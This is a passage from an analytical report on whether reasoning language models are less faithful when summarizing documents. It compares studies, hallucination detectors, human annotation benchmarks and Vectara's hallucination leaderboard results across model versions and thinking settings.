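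The LLM judge gave nearly full marks to every system. Its ranking was also nearly the reverse of the human one, with GPT-5 lowest of the five and "extract then summarize" tied for highest. Yuan and Zhang conclude that an LLM judge overestimates faithfulness and should not be the only measure of it. Vectara's annotators had exposed a similar weakness in judges given a general prompt.

### GPT-4.1 as the baseline

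Even if GPT-5 is more faithful than GPT-4.1, its reasoning training may not be the cause. OpenAI did not train o1, o3 or GPT-5 from GPT-4.1, which it released months after o1. It has not published which base models it used, so nobody outside the company can compare each reasoning model with its own base model. *Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) paired o1 with GPT-4o, but could only hypothesize that the two share a base model.

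GPT-5 looks more faithful than a non-reasoning model if the baseline is GPT-4.1, but no different if it is GPT-4o. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarize the same 1,800 conversations, which included chats, interviews, meetings and medical consultations. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, split each summary into single claims and checked each claim against the conversation. It found support for 96.4% of GPT-5's claims, 95.2% of GPT-4.1's and 96.3% of GPT-4o's.

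SummaC and AlignScore may also score an accurate paraphrase lower than a sentence copied from the source, though copied sentences are usually faithful and should score well. Yuan and Zhang found that systems whose wording departed further from the source tended to have lower SummaC scores. Of the twelve systems, GPT-5 stayed closest to the source's wording. Its share of new wording was only slightly lower than plain GPT-4.1's (59.5% against 61.3%), but its lead without examples was also slight, so copying could explain it. Copying cannot have helped o1 and o3 in the same way, because both used more new wording than plain GPT-4.1.

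### More thinking in the same model

Varying how long a single model thinks avoids the baseline problem, because the parameters stay the same. Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's effort setting from minimal to high on how-to guides, scientific papers and scientific tables. As effort increased, AlignScore fell steadily, SummaC fell less, and similarity to the reference summaries hardly changed. Yuan and Zhang suggest that GPT-5 "over-thinks" the source and fills gaps that a summary should leave open.

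This result undermines their explanation of GPT-5's lead. If GPT-5 is most faithful when it thinks least, its thinking probably isn't why it is more faithful than GPT-4.1. Its training could be the cause, but so could any other difference between the two models.

Yuan and Zhang repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lets a user cap the number of thinking tokens. Setting the cap to zero turns thinking off.

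| Documents | Detector | No thinking | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | SummaC | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| News articles | AlignScore | 0.492 | 0.616 | 0.528 |
| Scientific papers | SummaC | 0.483 | 0.476 | 0.532 |
| Scientific papers | AlignScore | 0.878 | 0.976 | 0.747 |
| Scientific tables | SummaC | 0.307 | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| Scientific tables | AlignScore | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

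Gemini's scores did not decline steadily. Its AlignScore was highest with 256 tokens on all three kinds of document. With 1,024 tokens, its summaries of scientific papers got their worst AlignScore and their best SummaC score, so the conclusion depends on the detector. The decline in GPT-5 may be real, but it was measured with the same two detectors and did not recur in Gemini, the only other model Yuan and Zhang tested.

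### Thinking switched on and off

Zhou and colleagues ran thinking and non-thinking versions of four models. They measured each summary's faithfulness and how many of the conversation's key facts it covered.

| Model | Claims supported, thinking off | Claims supported, thinking on | Key facts covered, thinking off | Key facts covered, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 95.3% | 93.9% | 59.8% | 68.9% |
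| GLM-4.6 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.2% | 93.8% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.9% | 92.6% | 50.9% | 56.8% |

Thinking never improved faithfulness here, but any reduction was small. At the 28-model average of about 22 claims per summary, Qwen3-235B would make about 1.0 unsupported claims per summary without thinking and 1.3 with it. With thinking, its summaries also covered nine percentage points more of the key facts. Zhou and colleagues recommend large non-reasoning models when avoiding hallucination matters most, and reasoning models when conciseness matters most.

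The drop for Qwen3-235B may not be entirely due to thinking. Alibaba has released this model both with a thinking switch and as two separately trained versions, so the pair may differ in training too. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.6 each have a switch, and their scores with and without thinking differ by 0 to 0.4 points. The judge's balanced accuracy against human labels (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) was 87%. A judge with that error rate could produce a 0.4-point gap just by treating two writing styles slightly differently.

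The same benchmark also compares DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The judge found support for 95.7% of R1's claims and 96.2% of V3's. The difference is statistically significant but very small compared with the fourfold gap measured with Vectara's detector, HHEM. The two measures differ because HHEM flags whole summaries, while Zhou and colleagues count individual claims. The judge may also have accepted true details that were not in the conversation.

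Jin and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on several sets of conversations, and report that the reasoning models were often wordier and less consistent with the facts. Most of their automatic scores measure similarity to a reference summary, which is not evidence of faithfulness. One version of BARTScore instead measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source conversation. Scores closer to zero are better. On everyday spoken English, o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same (−2.05 and −2.06), but DeepSeek's R1 did worse than V3 (−2.40 against −1.92) and Alibaba's QwQ-32B did worse than Qwen2.5-32B (−2.51 against −2.17). HHEM had shown the same pattern for these three developers. These are separately trained models, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of thinking.

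Thinking helped more on a stricter task. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a benchmark that gives a model a list of claims and asks it to write a text using only those claims. Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, Qwen3, QwQ and a distilled R1, did better with thinking on every task except one news summarization task, where the effect was mixed. However, the non-thinking runs penalized repeated words, which could make it harder to reproduce the supplied claims and may account for part of the apparent benefit of thinking.

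*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often still reason visibly in their answers with thinking switched off, and do so more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Summarization is open-ended, so some "non-thinking" summaries may come after a little reasoning, which would make the measured effect of thinking too small.

### Questions about a simulated world

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested thinking budgets on questions with definite answers rather than on summarization. Models were given text descriptions of simulated rooms as a source and asked about them. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is false in the simulated world. "Perceptual" questions are about things the model can read directly in the description, and "causal" questions require it to work out causes or consequences, such as which floor tiles will still be passable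 as a room floods.

| Thinking budget | GPT-5.5, all questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, perceptual | Claude Sonnet 4.6, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| Low | 5.0% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 7.7% | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| High | 4.8% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 25.9% |
| Maximum | not tested | 8.1% | 2.5% | 27.1% |

Thinking made no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse overall, but Sonnet's extra errors were mostly on causal questions. Its error rate on perceptual questions stayed the same or fell. Reporting what a document states is more like answering a perceptual question than a causal one, so these results give little reason to expect that more thinking would make Sonnet misreport a document.

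By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that thinking reduced errors when the source was a messy log of commands and their output, up to 60,000 characters long. Sonnet's error rate fell from 20.8% without thinking to 13.8% at the maximum budget, and GPT-5.5's fell from 13.6% to 5.1% with even a low budget. Most of GPT-5.5's gain was on questions about information in the log. On questions the log could not settle, where the model should have said so, GPT-5.5 was right 80.8% of the time without thinking, 76.9% at medium effort and 84.3% at high effort.

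### Questions about invented terms

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) gave models no source documents. They asked them about more than 60,000 plausible but invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answers without expressing enough doubt. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less with more thinking. Its rate fell from 54.8% at low effort to 41.0% at medium effort on questions about what an invented term meant, and from 72.7% to 43.9% on questions about where the term came from or was used.

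This is a closed-book test, so the improvement is not evidence of greater faithfulness to a document. The improvement may also be overstated, because GPT-OSS-20B often ran out of tokens before answering at medium effort, and Jung and Gonen counted only the questions it finished.

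## How well automatic detectors agree with human readers

Yuan and Zhang's two detectors gave opposite results on the same Gemini summaries of scientific papers, and Vectara's detector ranked o1 and GPT-4o in the opposite order from its LLM judges. To decide which method to trust, readers need to know how each one works and how often it agrees with people who have read both the source and the output.

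### How the instruments work

Many detectors build on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. NLI models learn from pairs of single sentences, so they do badly when the input is a whole document. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) identified this mismatch and introduced a method that splits the texts into sentences, scores pairs of them and combines the scores. The method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, five points better than earlier work. A detector that passes everything or guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

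Comparing an answer with one source sentence at a time can miss support that is spread across several sentences. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new detector, gives the example of a company's free-trial rules. One sentence allows extensions only for the free trial, another allows them only for new users who have verified their identity, and a third sets a limit of one seven-day extension. An answer saying that verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days is faithful, but no single sentence implies it.

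AlignScore compares each sentence of a summary with a longer stretch of the source. It uses a small language model trained on seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains, the method cuts the source into chunks $c_j$ of about 350 tokens and scores each summary sentence $s_i$ against every chunk. It keeps the best score $a$ for each sentence and averages over the $n$ sentences:

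$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\, a(c_j, s_i)$$

Because AlignScore averages scores across sentences, it penalizes an invented sentence less in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one invented sentence scores 0.05, the summary still gets 0.86. In a two-sentence summary, the same invention would lower the score to 0.50. This matters when the models being compared write summaries of different lengths.

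Vectara's hallucination evaluation model (HHEM) gives each pair of source and summary a single score. Vectara trained an early version on natural language inference data and then on examples that people had labelled for factual consistency, according to that version's model card. It keeps most details of the later training confidential. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters.

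Vectara's post announcing HHEM-2.1 includes an example about the film *Boyhood*. The source doesn't name a director or writer, but the summary names both. The first open version of HHEM scored the summary 0.98, missing the added names, while HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.26.

An LLM judge's error rate can change without warning. Vectara tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 as judges with the same prompt template as an earlier study, but found their precision and recall nearly swapped compared with that study's results. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful texts that get flagged. Vectara suspected that OpenAI had updated the models between the two tests.

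FaithJudge, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), gives the judge other models' summaries of the same article as examples, with the errors that people marked in them. It therefore works only on articles for which people have already labelled some summaries.

### From measured rates to true rates

A detector's mistakes can change a comparison between models. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity, which is another name for recall, is the share of unfaithful outputs that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of faithful outputs that it passes. The flagged outputs consist of the unfaithful ones it catches and the faithful ones it flags by mistake, so

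$$\text{measured} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

where "measured" is the hallucination rate the detector reports and "true" is the real share of unfaithful outputs.

In an invented example, two models are each unfaithful in 12% of their outputs, and the detector never flags a faithful output. The first model's errors are plain additions, such as an extra name or date, and the detector catches 80% of them. The second model's errors are subtle distortions, such as "may" turned into "will", and the detector catches 30%. The measured rates are 0.80 × 12% = 9.6% and 0.30 × 12% = 3.6%. The first model's measured rate is almost three times the second's, although the two are equally unfaithful.

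False alarms make the models look more alike. If the detector also flagged 5% of faithful outputs, the rates would be 14.0% and 8.0%. When sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so an imperfect detector understates the difference.

A gap in detector scores between a reasoning model and an ordinary one could therefore come from the kinds of errors each makes. In Vectara's check, HHEM caught most of R1's unfaithful summaries and missed most of V3's, but how Vectara chose the summaries could also explain that.

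### FaithBench and the summaries that divide detectors

Bao and colleagues built *FaithBench* from summaries by ten models on Vectara's leaderboard. They ran five detectors on the summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, two of Google's detectors, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They wanted summaries on which the detectors disagreed, because they thought obvious errors were not worth an expert's time. They kept an article if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries, then removed garbled passages and some sports stories that the annotators could not follow. The first version had 660 summaries of 66 articles.

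Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspect phrase and labeled it "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". "Unwanted" covered contradictions and unsupported claims that were also untrue. "Benign" covered unsupported claims that were true or acceptable to a reader, and "questionable" covered disputable cases. Each summary received the most serious label given to any of its phrases, or "consistent" if no phrases were marked.

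Bao and colleagues then tested how well detectors separate unwanted and questionable summaries from benign and consistent ones. GPT-4-Turbo as a judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%, its open version 51.4%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo 44.9%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The way the summaries were chosen almost guarantees such results. When two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on such summaries is 50% however good they are elsewhere. If five detectors split three to two, their average accuracy is either 60% or 40%. The selection also picked out articles that cause errors. GPT-4o had unwanted hallucinations in 39% of its *FaithBench* summaries, whereas HHEM had flagged only 1.5% of GPT-4o's summaries on the full leaderboard. Bao and colleagues warn that neither the models' hallucination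 rates nor the detectors' scores apply to summaries in general.

Tamber and colleagues ran the same detectors on *FaithBench* and three other human-labelled collections. AggreFact contains summaries by models from before ChatGPT, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. The table gives balanced accuracy for judging each summary as a whole.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
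|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, FACTS prompt | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, FACTS prompt | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

Every detector did worst on *FaithBench*, even AlignScore and MiniCheck, which were not among the five detectors used to choose its summaries. The summaries that are hard for those five are probably hard for these two as well. HHEM's 64% to 77% on the other three collections is a fairer guide to its accuracy, and large general models usually did better than HHEM there. AlignScore was close to chance on two of those three collections, which weakens the evidence from Yuan and Zhang's comparison of OpenAI's models, because AlignScore was one of the two detectors used.

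HHEM's balanced accuracy was near 50% because it passed nearly every summary, not because it was guessing. Tamber and colleagues also published its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the faithful and unfaithful classes. The two scores and the number of summaries in each class imply that HHEM flagged only about 8% of the unwanted summaries and passed about 97% of the consistent ones.

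Splitting each summary into single claims before scoring made HHEM much stricter. Its balanced accuracy rose to 66.7%, and the same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 73%. HHEM can therefore miss nine in ten serious errors when it scores whole summaries, and raise many false alarms when it scores single claims.

### Judging with labelled examples

FaithJudge did much better on *FaithBench*. With o3-mini as the judge, its balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the same model using the FACTS prompt. Tamber and colleagues used a later version of *FaithBench*, with 750 summaries, and for each summary they gave the judge the other nine labelled summaries of the same article.

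| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 34 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 | 13% |

Excluding the two middle labels gives a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. Adding more labelled examples to the prompt raised sensitivity considerably and lowered specificity slightly.

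Even these error rates would distort a ranking. With a specificity of 87%, a model that never made an error would have a measured error rate of 13%. By the formula above, true rates of 5% and 15% would be measured as about 17% and 24%, reducing a threefold difference to a factor of 1.4. The distortion may be smaller on ordinary articles, since *FaithBench* is unusually hard. Some apparent detector mistakes may also be annotation errors, because Tamber and colleagues noticed wrong labels in the collection.

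### RAGTruth and the errors its annotators missed

*FaithBench* contains only summaries, but *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers three grounded tasks: summarizing news, answering questions from retrieved passages, and describing a business from structured data. It contains nearly 18,000 outputs from six models. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field read each output and marked every unfaithful phrase. They classified each phrase as a contradiction or an unsupported addition, and as evident or subtle. In one example, the model says that 3D ultrasound pictures are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, but the passages give that range for good pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones.

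*RAGTruth* became a standard test for detectors and a source of training data. Tamber and colleagues disclose that HHEM-2.1-Open was trained partly on it. RAGTruth's labels were far from complete. When Blue Guardrails, a company that sells a hallucination detector, had two annotators independently reread 408 of the outputs, the number of marked phrases rose from 86 to 865. The company released the result as RAGTruth++.

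Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's detector, HHEM, on RAGTruth++, giving it each answer with its full source and using a cut-off of 0.5. All the answers it flagged were unfaithful (100% precision), but it flagged only 26.9% of the unfaithful answers (recall). If recall were the same elsewhere, a measured rate of 4% unfaithful answers would mean a true rate of about 15%. Recall may differ elsewhere, because the answers in this test came from 2023 models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. It is also unclear which version of HHEM they tested, since they describe a commercial service but cite the open model.

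Yu and colleagues also relabelled all 2,675 outputs in *RAGTruth*'s test set and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. HHEM did better on this set, with a precision of 89.4% and a recall of 60.8%. The larger set includes descriptions of businesses, where *RAGTruth*'s models made far more errors than in the other tasks, and an answer with several errors is easier to catch.

The relabelling method may also have raised HHEM's recall. A language model compared its own verdicts with the old labels, and two authors then reread only the 58% of outputs where the two differed. Errors that both the original annotators and the language model missed stayed unmarked, so HHEM's recall did not fall if it missed them too. A random check of 70 unreviewed cases found over 98% of them correct, which limits how large this effect can be.

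Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 phrases that they added to the old labels:

| Kind of error | Share of added phrases |
|---|---|
| Generalizing beyond the source | 38.6% |
| Wrong numbers or logic | 25.4% |
| Stating an inference as fact | 17.5% |
| Prior knowledge replacing the source | 8.1% |
| Other | 10.3% |

Many of the errors that the first annotators overlooked are small. According to one source, an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source named the plaintiff in a lawsuit as Joe Doe, and the model changed it to the more familiar John Doe. Facts recalled from memory, the most obvious worry about reasoning models, account for only a small part of these errors.

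These missing labels can also make LLM judges look less precise than they are. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on *RAGTruth*'s questions with the original labels and found 86% recall but only 48% precision. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had marked. But judges do also raise real false alarms. *LEMON* (2026), a study of monitoring models through their internal attention patterns, used Qwen2.5-32B to label new outputs for *RAGTruth*'s tasks. In a sample that was checked, the judge's mistakes were mostly false alarms, and it rarely missed a clear hallucination. Vectara's judges erred the other way and passed most of R1's additions, so LLM judges don't consistently err in one direction.

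### Newer detectors, recent models and longer documents

Small detectors have improved. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check a claim against a document and explain its verdict. They first trained it to imitate verdicts and explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode. They then used GRPO to reward it for a correct verdict, the right format, and an explanation that led a weaker, untrained model to the correct verdict.

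The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the two classes and then over 12 datasets.

| Detector or judge | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 84.4 |
| o3 | 82.1 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, not thinking | 76.8 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Without the reinforcement learning stage, FaithLens scored 82.6. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model better at comparing a claim with a source when the reward depends on that comparison, though FaithLens is a model for checking text, not writing it. Thinking also raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score as a judge by almost eight points.

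These scores are for single claims. Other researchers had cleaned the labels after finding that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled. Whole answers drawn from long sources are harder to check. Chen and colleagues' TRIVIA+ collection contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied passages, some as long as 94,000 characters. About 35% of the answers are unfaithful. The table shows the F1 for detecting these unfaithful answers, by source length. SelfCheckGPT, the third detector, samples several answers from a model and checks whether they agree.

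| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned as a detector | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |

Every detector got worse on sources longer than 5,000 characters, which is only about 800 words. Part of the drop could come from a different mix of answers, because F1 also depends on how many answers are unfaithful. If 35% of the answers about long sources were unfaithful, flagging every answer as unfaithful would give an F1 of 0.52, slightly higher than two of these detectors scored. Vectara's newer commercial model, HHEM-2.3, may do better on long sources. The company's *Hallucination Detection: Commercial vs Open Source, a Deep Dive* reports that it beat HHEM-2.1-Open on both shorter and longer texts from *RAGTruth*,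 though these are much shorter than the longest in TRIVIA+.

TRIVIA+ also shows that checking one language model against another can overstate its accuracy. With three worked examples in its prompt, the Claude judge scored 0.93 against labels written by a language model but only 0.69 against labels from human annotators. The two models probably made many of the same mistakes.

These collections provide little evidence about current reasoning models. *RAGTruth* and *FaithBench* contain outputs only from ordinary chat models, and the models in TRIVIA+ date from 2024 or earlier. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* had seven more recent models use documents from the European Medicines Agency to answer 69 questions from healthcare professionals. People then marked the errors in the 483 answers. Six existing detectors correctly judged between 53.6% and 62.3% of the answers. Vectara's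 scored lowest, and a method using GPT-5.2 as a judge scored 62.0%.

Blue Guardrails says that flagging every answer would be right about 45% of the time, so passing every answer would be right about 55% of the time, which is better than Vectara's result. That comparison is a little unfair to Vectara, because Blue Guardrails set the cut-off to give the best F1 rather than the best accuracy. Blue Guardrails also reports 94.4% for its own product on its own test, so someone without a commercial interest needs to repeat the comparison. The accuracy figures combine all seven models' answers, so they cannot show whether a reasoning model's errors are easier or harder for detectors to catch.

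### Whether a benign addition is an error

Part of the disagreement between detectors and people is over what counts as a hallucination. Niu and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards is a hallucination if the source doesn't mention payment, even if the claim may be true. They argue that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their stored knowledge can be out of date, and that developers usually tell models not to add unsupported facts.

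Yu and colleagues add a practical reason for the strict rule, which is that a reader can check every claim using only the supplied documents. They give the example of a customer asking whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer varies between plans and changes over time, so a model's memory is unreliable even when it happens to be right.

The argument for the lenient view is that people often value the knowledge and reasoning a model contributes, as Bao and colleagues note. For example, a summary that adds that *Rio* is an animated film informs readers without misleading them. Bao and colleagues' detector test grouped benign summaries with consistent ones.

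The choice of which hallucinations to count can change how models compare. In *FaithBench*, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had unwanted hallucinations, compared with 70% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. When benign and questionable cases also count, both models are at 84%. This stricter count doesn't reflect that Claude's additions were more often true, as R1's were in Vectara's check.

The strict count is the relevant one for testing whether training makes models add things that are not in the source, because it includes additions that are true. The lenient count is for judging whether the additions do harm. *RAGTruth* supports both, since its annotators gave an extra label to additions that may be true, and readers can exclude these to get the lenient count.

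Even experts find it difficult to separate the two kinds reliably. *FaithBench* measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.68 with benign summaries counted as consistent, and to 0.58 with questionable ones as a third group. These figures were measured after the annotators discussed their differences. Before that, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

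High agreement between annotators can also overstate their accuracy. In *RAGTruth*, pairs of annotators agreed on whether an output contained any hallucination 91.8% of the time, and on 78.8% of the marked phrases. But two people who overlook the same phrase count as agreeing, and the later rereading of 408 outputs found ten times as many errors. On TRIVIA+, which has longer sources, a single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time.

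Automatic detectors are also poor at distinguishing benign summaries from consistent and unwanted ones. When Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to sort summaries into these three categories, it correctly labeled only 10 of the 84 benign ones. It labeled 51 of them consistent and 23 unwanted.

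## Vectara's leaderboard before and after its 2025 change of articles

Much of the public case against reasoning models comes from Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, which ranks models by the share of their summaries that its detector, HHEM, flags. In November 2025 Vectara replaced the articles the models summarize. Several reasoning models that had done well on the old articles did badly on the new ones.

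### The old articles and the crowded top

Vectara's public *hallucination-leaderboard* repository held results for about 160 models on 12 August 2025. Vectara had given each model about 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. The twenty best models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.8%.

With 1,000 articles, chance makes rates this low uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points either way. A model whose long-run rate is 1.4% would usually score between 0.7% and 2.1%, and 27 of the models fell in that range. When OpenAI released GPT-5, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* put GPT-5's rate 0.09 percentage points below GPT-4o's, a difference of about one summary in 1,000.

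Before the change, reasoning models were spread throughout the leaderboard. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort had the fourth-lowest hallucination rate, 0.8%, and GPT-5 at high effort and o1-mini both had 1.4%. But the larger o3 had 6.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 was near the bottom. GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the oldest models listed, had a lower rate than o1, 1.9% against 2.4%. Vectara said it built a harder test partly because the top scores were clustered together.

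### What changed besides the articles

The new set has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a journalist's account of having panic attacks, and its high-complexity example is a page from a device manual explaining which groups of pins set the boot order, the data bus width and the Ethernet mode. A model summarizing that page could easily misread it and give one group of pins the job of another, which would contradict the source rather than add something from memory.

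Vectara also rewrote the prompt. Under the old one, the model had to stick to the passage and cover its core information. Under the new one, it must also avoid inference and internal knowledge, and keep the summary within 20% of the passage's length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a set sentence saying that it cannot summarize the text. Models can therefore decline to summarize fragments like the two lines about *Weekly Idol* that R1 had filled in from memory. A summary containing a valid inference would violate the new prompt but still be faithful.

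The detector also changed. The August 2025 results came from HHEM-2.1, while DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the repository, lists HHEM-2.3 in May 2026. Vectara's launch post gives a cut-off of 0.5, but the scores Vectara published for DeepSeek-V3 on the old articles imply a higher one. So when a model's rate rises between the two versions of the leaderboard, the new articles may not be the only cause. Comparing models within one version of the leaderboard avoids this problem.

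### How individual models moved

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44th in the August table, had the lowest hallucination rate when the new leaderboard launched, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest reasoning model, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Vectara named five more "thinking models" with rates above 10%: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1.

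The table below compares these results with the old ones for models with scores on both tests. The exact new rates for Llama, Grok 3 and R1 come from *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a post by CodingFleet, which sells access to AI models.

| Model | Old articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Grok 3 | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.4% | over 10% |
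| Grok-4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high effort, 4.9% at minimal | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (January 2025 version), 7.7% (May 2025 version) | 11.3% |

The first three models normally answer without thinking, and two of them did about as well on the new articles as on the old. The hallucination rates for GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4 and GPT-5 at least doubled. This is the most suggestive evidence on the leaderboard that reasoning models struggle particularly with long or difficult documents. But Vectara and CodingFleet chose which seven models to mention, and a full list might show a less clear pattern. The launch post also reports no human check of HHEM's new verdicts, so HHEM may be flagging some accurate paraphrases of technical text as hallucinations.

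By May 2026 the leading companies' newer models were closer together. CodingFleet took these rates from the leaderboard that month:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| GLM-5 | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% |
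| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was about three points lower than its predecessor's, so a developer can reduce the problem without giving up reasoning. CodingFleet's list does not give the thinking setting for any of these models, so it can't be used to judge the effect of thinking.

### One model at several levels of effort

The August 2025 table is more useful for that purpose, because Vectara ran three models at more than one setting.

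| Model and setting | Hallucination rate | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9% | 84 words |
| GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% | 96 words |
| o4-mini, low effort | 6.8% | 82 words |
| o4-mini, default effort | 4.6% | 82 words |
| o4-mini, high effort | 5.1% | 79 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 4.4% | 98 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 4.5% | 100 words |

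More thinking cut GPT-5's hallucination rate by more than two-thirds, a drop far too large to be due to chance. It probably helped o4-mini a little and made no difference to Claude. None of the three became clearly less faithful.

Yuan and Zhang found the reverse for GPT-5, but they tested it on scientific papers, scientific tables and how-to guides, while Vectara's old articles were mostly short news stories. Both findings could be right if thinking helps GPT-5 with simple documents and hurts it with technical ones. That would also fit GPT-5's poor result on the new articles. The disagreement could equally come from the detectors.

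The same table weakens the best-known comparison of all. DeepSeek updated both of its models in the spring of 2025, and the fourfold gap between V3 and R1 disappeared:

| Version | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| First releases | V3: 3.9% | R1: 14.3% |
| Updates of spring 2025 | V3-0324: 8.0% | R1-0528: 7.7% |

R1's hallucination rate nearly halved while V3's doubled. Both changes happened on the old articles and are too large to be chance. DeepSeek removed a good part of whatever made the first R1 add so much that wasn't in the articles, and the new R1 is still a reasoning model. Something in V3's update made an ordinary chat model hallucinate about as often as the new R1.

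### How much summary length could explain

If each sentence has a probability $p$ of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance that a summary of $n$ sentences contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

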